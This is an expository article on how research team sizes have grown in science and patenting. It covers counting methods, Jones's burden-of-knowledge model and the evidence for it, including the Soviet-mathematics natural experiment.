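# Team size and productivity in science and invention

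## How research teams are counted and how they have grown

Research team size is the number of authors listed on a paper or inventors listed on a patent. In the mid-1950s the average paper in science and engineering had about two authors. The average medical paper now has about seven, and papers from the largest physics experiments have thousands. Economists and sociologists of science have followed this growth for decades, largely because they want to know how much ten researchers produce together compared with one.

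A team of ten might produce more or less than ten times as much as one researcher working alone. Ten specialists may solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, but they may also lose much of the week to meetings, wait for one another's results, or do the same work twice. How output changes with team size matters to anyone who funds laboratories, and lately also to companies that run many copies of an AI model as research workers and have to estimate how much another thousand copies will add.

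### What team size counts

A team in this sense differs from a laboratory. A laboratory with thirty members may publish a dozen papers a year with four or five names on each, and a single paper may have authors from laboratories on different continents. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, describe an analysis of 4.2 million papers from 1975 to 2005. Collaborations between universities quadrupled in science and engineering over that period, and by 2005 they accounted for 32.8 percent of all papers in those fields.

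The workforce of a field is a third quantity, meaning everyone who does research in, say, crystallography. It can double while team size stays at four if the number of teams also doubles. Workforce and team size are worth separating because they lead to different losses. The effort co-authors spend keeping each other informed depends on the size of their team, while groups of any size can waste effort by unknowingly chasing the same result in a crowded field.

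Counting the names on one paper is easy. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2023) count the distinct author identifiers attached to each record in *SciSciNet*, an open database of 134 million publications. Output per person is harder to measure, because the analyst must also decide whether the Y. Wang on one paper is the same person as the Y. Wang on another. Lin and colleagues say that matching names is still a major challenge, and mistakes in matching cause errors in any figure for papers per researcher.

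### Citations and the division of credit

Comparing teams also requires a measure of what they produce. The simplest is the number of papers, but some papers are used far more than others, so most studies also count citations, the number of later papers that list a given paper among their references. Raw citation counts are misleading because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and because biologists publish and cite more than mathematicians, so their papers collect more citations. Researchers usually correct for this by counting only the citations from a paper's first five or ten years, and by dividing its citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 30 citations scores 3 if the average for its field and year is 10.

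Even a corrected score measures how much other researchers used or noticed a paper, which is a fair proxy for its importance but a poor guide to whether its findings are true. The score can also favor larger teams, because a paper with ten authors has ten people who may cite it in their own later work.

A researcher's measured output depends on how credit for joint papers is divided. Under whole counting, each author of a four-author paper receives credit for one full paper, so together they appear to have written four. Under fractional counting, each receives a quarter. Someone with four such papers in a year has an output of 4 by whole counting but only 1 by fractional counting, which is also the output of a colleague who wrote one paper alone. *Ethics of using language editing services in an era of digital communication* (2013) criticizes whole counting for leaving papers and citations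 ["magically multiplied by the number of authors"](the essay's phrase).

NCSES, the US statistics agency for science, similarly gives a county credit for a patent in proportion to the share of the patent's inventors who live there, according to its *Technical Appendix*.

The choice of rule can reverse a finding. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, applied both rules to 17 million papers published between 2000 and 2024. By whole counting, the average author's yearly output rose until 2020. By fractional counting it fell by about 10 percent over the same two decades. (They report a steeper fall after 2020, but they also suspect that the database is slow to register recent papers, so the earlier figure is the safer one.)

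There is a simple piece of arithmetic behind the fractional figure. The shares of each paper add up to one, so the shares of all papers add up to the number of papers, and the average per author is

average fractional output = papers published in the year ÷ people who published in the year.

This average is the same whether the first author gets half the credit or a tenth. A fall means only that the number of authors grew faster than the number of papers. In astronomy, an extreme case, *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) puts the ratio at more than 2 papers per author in the nineteenth century and 0.3 in 2025. The average paper in 2025 had about ten authors, so the average astronomer still had their name on about three papers that year.

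### Why big and small teams are hard to compare

Nobody assigns researchers to teams at random. A theorist with a pencil-and-paper problem may work alone, while detecting gravitational waves requires two detectors with four-kilometre tunnels and the people to run them. If the gravitational-wave paper gets more citations, its topic may explain the difference better than its number of authors.

Researchers also choose whether to collaborate and with whom. Wang and Barabási report that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, starting in 1963, interviewed 41 of the 55 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. She found them more willing to collaborate than their less prominent colleagues. Researchers at elite universities also tend to choose co-authors at other elite universities. Among 2,034 Stanford faculty members, collaborations produced more grant applications, won grants more often and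 brought in larger sums. A large team may therefore start with better researchers and more equipment, so a difference in average results between large and small teams may reflect those advantages as well as team size.

Comparing papers from the same field and year removes part of the problem. Comparing a scientist's solo papers with their team papers removes more of it, though the scientist still chose which projects to do alone. Published papers also leave out failed projects, so researchers cannot use author lists to tell whether large and small collaborations collapse at different rates.

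### Growth from 1955 to 2000

A simple count of authors over time is still possible, and the best-known is in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007). It covers 19.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, and 2.1 million US patents. The papers start in 1955 for science and engineering, 1956 for the social sciences and 1975 for the arts and humanities. The patents also start in 1975.

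In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, or about 1.4 percent a year. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.7 to 2.3 over 25 years, or about 1.2 percent a year. In the social sciences, teams of two or more wrote 17.5 percent of papers in the first year of data and 51.5 percent in 2000.

Expensive equipment cannot be the whole story, because fields that need little of it moved too. Mathematicians went from 1.22 authors per paper to 1.84, and the share of their papers with more than one author went from 19 to 57 percent. Economists wrote 9 percent of their papers in teams in the late 1950s and 52 percent in the late 1990s. Of the 171 subfields of science and engineering, 170 had larger teams at the end than at the beginning, as did all 54 subfields of the social sciences and all 36 classes of patent. (Team papers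 also drew more citations on average, which is a separate matter from their number.)

The humanities were the exception, and solo authors still wrote over 90 percent of papers. The average number of authors per paper hardly changed in history, philosophy and literature in twenty years. In archaeology, which has digs and laboratories, it rose from 1.32 to 1.79. The data exclude books, so they miss much of what historians and literary scholars write.

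### Growth since 2000

Several newer counts extend the series into the 2020s. *Identification of hyperauthorship in scientific publications* (Sánchez-Jiménez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 52 million publications from Scopus, another large index, and *Appendix B. Hyperauthorship data for ASJC categories in 2024* gives the figures for about 310 subject categories. The table below compares some of these with the averages from Wuchty and colleagues. The two indexes cover different journals and classify fields differently, so the comparison between 2000 and 2024 is only approximate.

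| Field | Mean, first five years of data | Mean, 1996–2000 | Mean, 2024 | Median, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.02 (1955–59) | 4.39 | 6.9 | 6 |
| Physics | 1.72 (1955–59) | 4.05 | 8.0 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 1.22 (1955–59) | 1.84 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Psychology | 1.47 (1956–60) | 2.57 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Economics | 1.10 (1956–60) | 1.71 | 2.9 | 3 |
| History | 1.06 (1975–79) | 1.08 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1.05 (1975–79) | 1.06 | 1.6 | 1 |
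| Literature | 1.05 (1975–79) | 1.07 | 1.4 | 1 |

Even in the humanities, teams seem to have begun to grow, although the typical history paper still has one author. Counts within a single database also show growth. Cunningham and colleagues found increases in all 23 of their fields, and in computer science the number of authors per paper rose from 2.6 in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024. For patents, *The Team-Based Reality of Modern Innovation* (Crouch, 2024) reports from US patent-office data that the average utility patent had 1.7 inventors in 1976 and 3.2 in 2024. The average was 2.3 in 2000, so it grew by about 1.4 percent a year from then to 2024, slightly faster than before 2000.

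A few papers have so many authors that they can distort the average for a small field. The paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves, by the LIGO observatory, had more than 1,000 authors. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Written by many hands* describes a survey of 15.7 million articles that found 573 papers with more than a thousand authors from 2009 to 2013 and 1,315 between 2013 and 2018, together roughly one article in 8,000. In nuclear and high-energy physics, the mean in 2024 was 27.6 authors and the median was 4. Ninety-nine papers with four authors each and one paper with 2,400 would give about the same mean and median.

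Analysts handle papers with very long author lists in different ways. The Institute for Scientific Information recommends removing articles with more than 100 authors or 30 countries from national comparisons (Price 2019, *New Report From ISI/Clarivate*). Cunningham and colleagues trim the extreme values before averaging. Sánchez-Jiménez and colleagues fit a cutoff to each field and year and count lists above it as abnormally long. The cutoff was three authors in parts of the social sciences in the early 2000s and is over 40 for recent papers in medicine and physics. By that standard, the share of papers with abnormally long lists rose only from 0.81 percent in 2003 to 1.01 percent in 2024.

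The rise is steeper when measured as the share of papers above a fixed number of authors. In the six fields studied in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), the share of papers with more than 20 authors rose from 0.41 percent in 2010–2014 to 0.97 percent in 2023–2025. In physics and astronomy, it reached 3.80 percent.

The ordinary paper has more authors than it had a generation ago. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) tracks the number of authors per paper from 1991 to 2024. The mean about doubled, from four to eight, while the median rose from three to five and the lower quartile from two to three. A handful of papers with thousands of authors could not have raised the median, so they do not explain the general trend.

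### A possible change after 2022

The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades, but the trend shifted upward in most fields after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) compares the trend before and after the release, using over 300 million works in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. It reports an upward shift in 23 of 26 fields, and in 11 of those the solo share began to rise. Chemistry and physics showed almost no change in their solo shares. The growth in average team size also flattened or reversed in most fields, though less uniformly.

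Matsui suspects that language models now do some of the writing, coding and statistics that co-authors used to do. Two details fit. The change appears among researchers who had previously published only with others, and their solo papers stay close to the subjects of their joint work while leaning towards computation. But among journals and other outlets that the catalogue covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, the decline of solo papers only slowed down. I would trust the slowing

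 more than the reversal.

Two smaller studies also associate AI-assisted writing with smaller teams. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026), papers from the PLoS journals with strong signs of AI-assisted writing had 5.81 authors on average, against 6.07 for matched papers without them. A similar gap in the Nature group's journals was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), papers in the journal PLOS ONE had about 6.6 authors in 2022. Teams then shrank when the first author was not a native English speaker, as would be expected if some co-authors had been included partly to help with the language. Neither study can show that AI made teams smaller, and a drop of a quarter of an author is small compared with the growth of the previous seventy years.

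### Whom author lists leave out, and whom they add

Author lists record who received credit, and local customs for giving credit vary. Technicians who run the instruments, programmers who write the analysis code and statisticians who advise on it may appear as authors, in the acknowledgements or nowhere. According to Wang and Barabási, the LIGO paper listed as authors even the engineers who designed the tunnels and the administrative staff who oversaw daily operations. A biology laboratory that thanks its technicians in a footnote may employ just as many people per result but list only five authors.

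Author lists can also err in the opposite direction by including honorary or "gift" authors, who did little or nothing. A department head may expect to be named on every paper, or junior colleagues may add one another to their papers to lengthen their publication lists. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) calls both honorary authors and ghost authors (people who did the work and go unnamed) prevalent. Some publication records are hard to explain except by honorary authorship. *Using Bibliometrics to Detect Unconventional Authorship Practices* (2024) describes an engineering professor who averaged one article a year from 2004 to 2021, then appeared on 747 articles in 2022 and 2023, about one a day, and was first author on three of them.

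Researchers who publish at least 40 papers in a year are rare, but their number is growing. Times Higher Education's *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* cites a count showing that their number rose by 66 percent between 2019 and 2023, while total publications rose by 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues suspect that gift authorship accounts for a good deal of the growth in team size. They argue that e-mail, shared software and online writing tools should have made collaboration easier, so fractional output per author should have held steady, and that gift authors would explain why it fell. The argument is suggestive at best, because output per author would also fall if research had become harder, if joint work took more effort than they assume, or if laboratories had made author lists more accurate by naming students and technicians who had always done part of the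 work.

Patents offer a partial check on whether courtesy authorship explains the growth of author lists. Under US law, only people who helped to conceive the claimed invention count as inventors. This excludes a technician who built the prototype to instructions and, at least in principle, a department head who only paid for it. Inventor lists have still lengthened at about the same yearly rate as author lists did before 2000, so courtesy is unlikely to be the main cause, though it may well inflate the figures for papers in some fields.

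Some journals and universities now try to record who did what. The CRediT scheme, for example, sorts contributions to a paper into 14 roles. Most of the long historical series predate such records and contain only people's names. A paper counts as solo in Matsui's data if it credits no human co-author, even if an unnamed assistant or a language model helped the author.

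## The burden of knowledge: why accumulated knowledge may require larger teams

Neither expensive equipment nor courtesy authorship seems enough to explain why teams have grown in so many fields. A general explanation would have to rest on something that mathematicians, inventors and biologists have in common. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that they share a growing stock of knowledge, part of which each newcomer must learn before adding to it. (Jones was also one of the three authors of the 2007 count of papers and patents. The Review of Economic Studies published the burden-of-knowledge article in 2009.)

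### Starting from nothing and learning slowly

The argument begins with the fact that knowledge is harder to pass on than equipment. Someone who buys or inherits a laboratory can use it the next morning, but a chemist's successor starts life knowing no chemistry, can learn it only at a limited rate, and has one lifetime to learn and use it.

Isaac Newton wrote to Robert Hooke in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Economists usually take this to mean that old knowledge helps people produce new knowledge. Jones points out that people "must first climb up their backs", meaning that they must learn existing knowledge before they can build on it, and that this becomes harder as the amount to learn grows.

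A newcomer can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower part of the field and depending on colleagues for the rest. Most researchers presumably do both.

Nobel laureates show signs of the first response. Over the twentieth century, the age at which they did their prize-winning work rose by about six years, and the age at which they received their highest degree by about four. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) finds that laureates and great inventors have become much less productive at young ages and have not made up for it after middle age, so they have fewer productive years. He links the late start closely to the age at which they finish a PhD.

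Jones illustrates the second response with the invention of the microprocessor, as told by the historian Michael Malone. The researcher Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor. They had an architecture, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Malone thinks Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, so the project needed him. A single inventor who understood both computer architecture and chip design might have managed alone, but learning both to the frontier would have taken longer than learning either one.

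### The circle of knowledge

The argument so far does not show which response will dominate. If researchers studied longer whenever there was more to learn, their expertise could stay as broad as before and teams would not need to grow. Jones therefore builds a model in which each person chooses how much to learn.

The model divides research into areas of application, such as airplanes or drugs, that each rest on several kinds of foundational knowledge. For airplanes these include fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science, and for drugs, immunology, protein synthesis and bioinformatics. The model arranges all of an area's foundational knowledge around a circle with a circumference of 1. A researcher picks a starting point on the circle and learns everything along an arc of length b, so someone with b = 0.25 has mastered a quarter of it.

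The length of the arc is the researcher's breadth of expertise. The depth of knowledge, D, is the amount there is to know in the area as a whole, so a researcher with breadth b learns an amount b × D. Her education costs

E = (b × D)^ε,

where ε (epsilon) measures how fast the cost rises with the amount learned. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

Depth grows as technology advances. The model summarises the state of technology in a single number, X, the productivity of the economy, and sets depth in proportion to

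X^δ.

The exponent δ (delta) is the percentage by which depth rises when productivity rises by one percent. Depth also differs between areas by a fixed factor, so airplanes can have a greater depth of knowledge than toys at every date.

Once educated, researchers have ideas at random moments, at a rate proportional to

X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β.

The last term makes researchers with broader knowledge more inventive, because they have more facts, theories and methods to combine. The middle term represents crowding. L is the number of people in the same specialty, and the more there are, the fewer new ideas each has, because they sometimes find the same thing. If σ (sigma) is 0.5, people in a specialty four times as large each have half as many new ideas. The first term allows ideas to become easier or harder to find as technology advances, for reasons unrelated to anyone's education.

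Having an idea is not enough to carry it out. Jones assumes that every project needs knowledge from the entire circle, and that the person with the idea recruits the fewest people who can supply it. The size of the team is therefore

1/b, rounded up to the next whole number.

A researcher who covers the whole circle works alone, but researchers who each cover 40 percent of it need teams of three, because two would leave 20 percent uncovered.

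The argument does not need to assume that every idea requires the entire circle. The working-paper version, *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005), lets some ideas require more of the circle than others. A researcher with a breadth of 0.4 can by herself carry out an idea that requires 0.3 of the circle, but she needs one partner for an idea that requires 0.7. If everyone's breadth falls to 0.2, the same ideas need teams of two and four.

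Teams would not grow, however, if specialists' ideas narrowed as fast as their expertise. If those two ideas shrank to 0.15 and 0.35 of the circle, one person would again be enough for the first and two for the second. Jones calls the range of a researcher's ideas her reach and the range of her knowledge her grasp. As long as reach shrinks more slowly than grasp, researchers need more partners as they specialize.

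### Why breadth may shrink

How much should a researcher learn? Becoming one percent broader raises her lifetime income from ideas by β percent, and raises the cost of her education by ε percent. She keeps broadening until the extra income only just covers the extra cost, which happens when

β × lifetime income from ideas = ε × cost of education.

Education therefore takes the same share of every researcher's income from ideas, β/ε. With β = 1 and ε = 2, it takes half. (β must be smaller than ε. Otherwise the returns to breadth would keep pace with its cost, and researchers would have no reason to stop at part of the circle.)

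The model links that income to the rest of the economy through career choice. People can become researchers or take ordinary jobs that need no education, and some will choose each career only if both leave them equally well off. Wages in ordinary jobs rise in proportion to productivity, so researchers' incomes must too. Since researchers spend a fixed share of their income on education, spending on education also rises in proportion to productivity.

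The rest is short:

(b × D)^ε is proportional to X,

so b × D is proportional to X^(1/ε),

and, since D is proportional to X^δ, b is proportional to X^(1/ε − δ).

Breadth shrinks as the economy grows only if δ is greater than 1/ε. When productivity rises by one percent, each new generation of researchers learns 1/ε percent more than the last, but the area contains δ percent more to know. If δ is larger, each researcher masters a smaller share of the area despite knowing more in total.

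Suppose that ε is 2, δ is 1, depth starts at 1, and researchers initially cover 40 percent of the circle. The table shows what happens as productivity doubles twice.

| Productivity (X) | Depth (D) | Amount each person learns (b × D) | Cost of education (E) | Breadth (b) | Team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 5 |

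By the end, researchers know twice as much as their predecessors, and learning it took four times as much effort. But the area contains four times as much knowledge, so each researcher knows 20 percent of it instead of 40 percent, and they need teams of five instead of three.

Teams need not grow if knowledge builds up more slowly. With δ = 0.5, breadth stays at 0.4 and teams stay at three. With δ = 0.25, breadth rises to about 0.57 after the two doublings, and two people are enough. Depth still grows in both cases, but spending on education keeps up with it or overtakes it.

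Spending on education rises in all these cases, and it would rise even if depth never changed, because researchers in a richer economy earn more from each idea and so have more reason to learn. With δ = 0, they would learn twice as much after the two doublings and cover 80 percent of the circle. Longer education alone is therefore poor evidence of a growing burden. Jones puts more weight on the combination of longer education and narrower expertise, because people who study more should become broader unless the amount to know is also growing.

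Jones acknowledges that the depth of knowledge could also fall if a scientific revolution simplified what newcomers have to learn, as when a single theory replaces a collection of special cases. Better teaching would help too, by letting students learn the same material more easily, although he expects human physiology to limit the gains.

### Why people in deep and shallow fields study equally long

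In the model, biotechnologists and toy designers spend the same amount of time on education, even if biotechnology has more knowledge to master. They differ only in how narrowly they specialize.

The reason is that people choose their field as well as their breadth. Suppose that area A is twice as deep as area B, that β is 1 and σ is 0.5, and that the two areas are otherwise alike. If equal numbers entered both, those in A would have to learn more to achieve the same breadth and would be worse off, so newcomers would favour B until crowding removed its advantage. This happens when A has a quarter as many researchers as B. Each researcher in A covers half as much of the circle, which halves her rate of ideas, but having fewer researchers in the area doubles it back to the rate in B.

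Incomes are then equal in the two areas, and education takes the same share of income in both, so spending on education is also equal. But A is twice as deep, so the same amount of learning covers half as large a share of it. Researchers in A therefore specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams.

A promising field likewise attracts more people, but they don't study longer. If ideas became twice as easy to find in field A, four times as many people would work there, and crowding would cancel each person's gain.

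The published model measures education by its cost, but the prediction is about years of study. In an appendix to the working paper, Jones measures education in years, so that learning more also delays the start of a career. He again finds that deep and shallow fields require equally long study and that study lengthens over time. This result depends on assuming that everyone is equally able to enter any field and that β and ε have the same values in every field. If broad knowledge were much more valuable in designing airplanes than in developing drugs, airplane designers would study longer.

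### Six facts about inventors

Jones compares this account with patent records, which include inventors' names, fields and citations for 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Three of the facts he reports concern changes over time, and three concern differences between areas. The working paper presents them as tests of the model's predictions, while the published article sets them out first and then uses the model to tie them together. This choice affects how impressive the match looks, because a model deserves less credit for matching facts its author set out to explain than for predicting them.

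The first fact is that patent teams grew, from an average of 1.73 inventors to 2.33. The 2007 count also showed this growth. Teams grew for every kind of patent owner, and about twice as fast for American patents as for foreign ones.

Inventors also start later. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Longer preparation is a likelier explanation than slower work on each invention, because Jones found that the intervals between inventors' successive patents were short and showed no clear trend. The time students took to finish a doctorate also rose in all major fields between 1967 and 1986.

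The age figures come from a less representative sample than the team figures. Patents do not record dates of birth, so Jones looked up inventors by name and postal code on the website AnyBirthday.com. He found a unique match for 56,281 people, about 7.5 percent of the American inventors in the data. The patents gave postal codes only for inventors who had not yet assigned their rights to a company or other organisation, so the sample over-represents people who had at some point worked independently. The trend in age remains after he adjusts for ownership, field and team size, but his main estimate uses only the 6,541 people who met the conditions on age and date.

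The third fact is that inventors became more specialised. Jones measures this by the chance that an inventor's next patent falls in a different technological class from the last one, reasoning that narrow specialists find it harder to switch. Among inventors working alone, the chance averaged 54 percent and fell by about 3 percentage points per decade, which he reads as a 6 percent rise in specialisation. He includes only inventors who applied again within three years, because people switch more often after long gaps, and long gaps can't appear near the end of the records. Without this restriction, specialisation would have seemed to rise even if nothing had changed.

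He leaves out teams because a team of narrow specialists can move between fields by changing its members. This makes the measure easier to interpret, but inventors who still work alone may not resemble the growing majority who work in teams. If generalists are best able to work without partners, the figures probably understate the trend.

The other three facts compare areas at a given time. The table shows six of the 36 technological categories and gives ages for people who got their first patent between the ages of 23 and 33.

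| Patent category | Inventors per patent | Average age at first invention | Chance that a solo inventor switches category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 2.91 | 29.9 | 25% |
| Biotechnology | 2.75 | 30.5 | 36% |
| Semiconductor devices | 2.25 | 29.3 | 34% |
| Nuclear and X-rays | 2.08 | 29.5 | 50% |
| Furniture and house fixtures | 1.42 | 29.1 | 50% |
| Amusement devices | 1.41 | 29.5 | 37% |

Teams in drugs are twice as large as teams in amusement devices, but the average age varies little and is between 29 and 30 in 31 of the 36 categories. Switching rates are harder to compare because some categories are broader than others, and an inventor can do more varied work within a broad category without leaving it.

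Jones measures the depth of knowledge in an area indirectly, by counting the earlier patents that a patent cites, the patents that those cite, and so on back to 1975. He treats a larger "tree" of citations as a sign of more underlying knowledge. He compares each patent with others from the same year because the trees grow rapidly over time.

Patents with larger trees have more inventors. By Jones's coefficients, a patent one standard deviation above the average depth has about 0.15 more inventors than an average one, and the difference between two and three standard deviations above the average is about 0.4 inventors. Below the average, the number of inventors barely changes with depth. Jones's text gives a larger figure, one extra inventor per standard deviation for patents with very deep trees, but the coefficients reach that slope only about seven standard deviations above the average,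 so the smaller figures are safer. At a given depth, larger teams cite slightly fewer patents, which suggests that their trees are not larger simply because they cite more.

Solo inventors in deeper areas also switch fields less often. In most estimates, the switching rate is about 1 to 2 percentage points lower when depth is one standard deviation greater. In the working paper, Jones gives this result less weight than the others because the trees capture only recent citations. A large tree may mark an area where inventions have recently come easily, which gives inventors good reason to stay whether or not they are narrow specialists.

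Age at first invention, however, hardly varies with depth; the largest estimate is about a tenth of a year per standard deviation. This is the most surprising of the six facts, and the model predicts it, but some of the agreement comes from how Jones selected the sample. In every field, he excluded people whose first patent came at 40, and averages taken within a ten-year window cannot differ much. He got similar results with other windows, but none that he reports is wider. The nearly equal ages therefore support the model less firmly than the large differences in team size do.

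### Teams that cost nothing

Jones's model assumes that forming and running a team takes no time, effort or money. A researcher with an idea finds the partners she needs, they carry it out at once, and she keeps all the profit. Five specialists lose no more time to meetings than three, and they never disagree or misunderstand one another. Jones makes this assumption so that any loss in the model comes from narrower expertise.

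The size of that loss depends on β, the exponent that links breadth to ideas. In the worked example, breadth fell from 0.4 to 0.2 and teams grew from three to five. If β is 1, each researcher then has half as many ideas as before, other things equal. If β is 0.1, she has only about 7 percent fewer, although teams have grown by exactly the same amount. None of the six facts measures β, so even if the burden of knowledge explains why teams grew, their growth cannot show how much each researcher lost. (The same exponent determines how strongly the narrowing slows economic growth in the model.)

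Real teams have drawbacks, and specialisation may increase them. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) follows an older argument by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy that specialists depend more on one another and so have more to coordinate. Jones (2021), in *The Rise of Research Teams*, adds that teamwork divides credit and obscures who earned it. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* estimates that teams in its sample grew by 37 percent between 2010 and 2022, and interprets this as more contributors coordinating around focused problems. This is consistent with researchers becoming more specialised, but the model does not account for the time they spend coordinating.

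The difficulty of assembling and coordinating teams would also affect how much researchers choose to learn. Jones notes that broad researchers would have a further advantage if teams were hard to assemble, because they need fewer partners. A researcher who expected to lose a day a week to meetings with four colleagues would have reason to learn more of the subject herself and recruit only two.

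## How well the burden of knowledge explains the growth of teams

Jones's six facts fit his account, but most of them also fit other accounts. Teams might have grown because equipment became expensive, distant colleagues became easy to reach, fields gained more potential collaborators, or the norms for listing someone as an author loosened. Several of these causes may have worked at once. To find out whether accumulating knowledge also contributed, economists need a case in which knowledge increased suddenly while the other causes did not change.

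### Equipment and communication

A particle accelerator can't be divided, so physicists who need one share it and often end up on the same papers. If this were the main reason for larger teams, teams would have grown in fields that rely on big instruments and stayed small elsewhere. The supplement to the 2007 count by Wuchty and colleagues shows that the average particle physics paper went from 3.6 authors in the late 1960s to 5.3 in the late 1990s. In mathematical physics, which needs little equipment, the average went from 1.4 in the early 1960s to 2.3. Both averages grew by about 1.4 percent a year.

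Equipment probably explains some of the growth in team size. Astronomers share telescopes, and the average number of authors on an astronomy paper rose from 1.4 in the late 1950s to 3.7 in the late 1990s, or about 2.4 percent a year. In mathematics it rose about 1 percent a year. Telescopes may explain why teams grew faster in astronomy, but not why they grew in mathematics.

Cheaper travel and e-mail are probably not the main reason teams grew. Author lists were already lengthening before electronic networks spread in the 1980s, and historians went on writing alone even though they presumably got e-mail at about the same time as economists. Cheaper travel and e-mail may do more to explain why co-authors now so often work at different universities.

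Easier collaboration is harder to rule out as a contributing cause. Specialists need partners, so anything that makes partners easier to work with also makes specialising more attractive. Teams could then grow and researchers could become narrower even if the amount to learn had not changed. But narrower training should be shorter, and inventors and Nobel laureates have been starting later. Their later start isn't decisive evidence, because in Jones's own model people in a richer economy study longer whether or not knowledge has become deeper.

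### Larger fields

Adam Smith argued that the size of a market limits how finely people can divide their work. In a field of thirty people, someone who has mastered a single technique may find nobody who needs it, but in a field of three thousand she will have plenty of partners. If this explains team growth, teams should have grown most in the fields that gained the most researchers.

Wuchty and colleagues tested this with a regression:

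log(team size) = a + b × log(number of researchers in the subfield),

adjusted for lasting differences between subfields and for changes over time that all subfields shared. In science and engineering, doubling the number of researchers went with an increase of only 2 percent in team size. The association was also small in the social sciences, and there was none in the arts and humanities.

The average subfield had about 13 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the beginning (2.6 log points), and its teams were about 80 percent larger (0.6 log points). With b at 0.02, that growth in researchers would make teams about 5 percent larger. On the logarithmic scale, this is 0.02 × 2.6 ÷ 0.6, or about 9 percent of the increase in team size.

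This estimate shows that subfields that expanded faster than the rest did not get much larger teams. But because the regression adjusts for changes shared across subfields, it would not detect an effect if the growth of science as a whole had made teamwork easier for everyone, for example by supporting more conferences.

### Authorship and credit

Gift authorship and new credit for technicians can lengthen author lists even if no one's expertise has narrowed. Pressure to publish can have the same effect. Researchers who need more papers for promotion have reason to spread their effort over several joint projects, so that one failure matters less. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) lists changing authorship customs and this spreading of risk among the alternatives to Jones's explanation.

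An exchange about AI research shows how hard it is to tell from papers alone whether the burden of knowledge explains the growth of teams. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, counted authors and references in 5,186 papers from twelve long-running journals and conferences, and in 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each. Both numbers rose over time, more steeply in the preprints, and he took this as good evidence of a growing burden of knowledge. A reader, Aaron Scher, replied that graduate students now have to produce more papers and that collaborating is one way to do it. Harrison conceded that he had overstated his case but pointed to the growth of teams on patents, where academic customs do not apply.

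Courtesy authorship also fits poorly with the evidence on specialisation. It should make researchers look broader, because a department head named on every paper from the department will seem to work on many subjects, but researchers look narrower in most of the available data.

### Mathematics after the Soviet collapse

The end of the Soviet Union provided something close to a direct test of Jones's account, because it added a large amount of knowledge to some fields of mathematics and little to others. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but nearly all of them needed official approval to travel, publish abroad or read foreign journals, and few people elsewhere read Russian. Their results began to spread through the West around 1990. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the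 answer. A Soviet colleague told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Agrawal and colleagues used 563,462 papers in theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010, leaving out any with a Soviet author. They ranked 33 subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers between 1984 and 1989. They mainly compared the top three subfields (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras).

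| Subfields | Authors per paper, 20 years before 1990 | Authors per paper, 20 years after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

If teams in the Soviet-rich subfields had grown only as fast as teams in the other subfields, they would have averaged 1.65 authors. They averaged 1.78, which is 8 percent more, and a regression that adjusts for subfield and year gives the same figure. The gap between the two groups had been stable from 1971 to 1990. To explain the extra growth, a change in equipment, e-mail or authorship customs would have to have affected Fourier analysis more than geometry, and only after 1990.

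Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also began to cite more Soviet work. In a sample of 1,012 papers, the extra citations came mainly from papers with more authors, as you would expect if they were teaming up to use the new results.

They also specialised more. The number of topics on which an author had published in the previous five years fell by 7 percent relative to authors in Soviet-poor subfields. Among people five years into their careers, it fell by 6 percent. But when Agrawal and colleagues compared the same authors before and after the collapse, the fall was only about 1 percent. This is roughly what Jones's model implies. Researchers in the model choose their breadth when they train, so newcomers should adjust more than established researchers.

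Soviet mathematicians also moved west themselves, which complicates the test. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive. They were also more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing, and they wrote fewer outstanding papers. People under that pressure might collaborate to spread their risks, even if they didn't need each other's knowledge.

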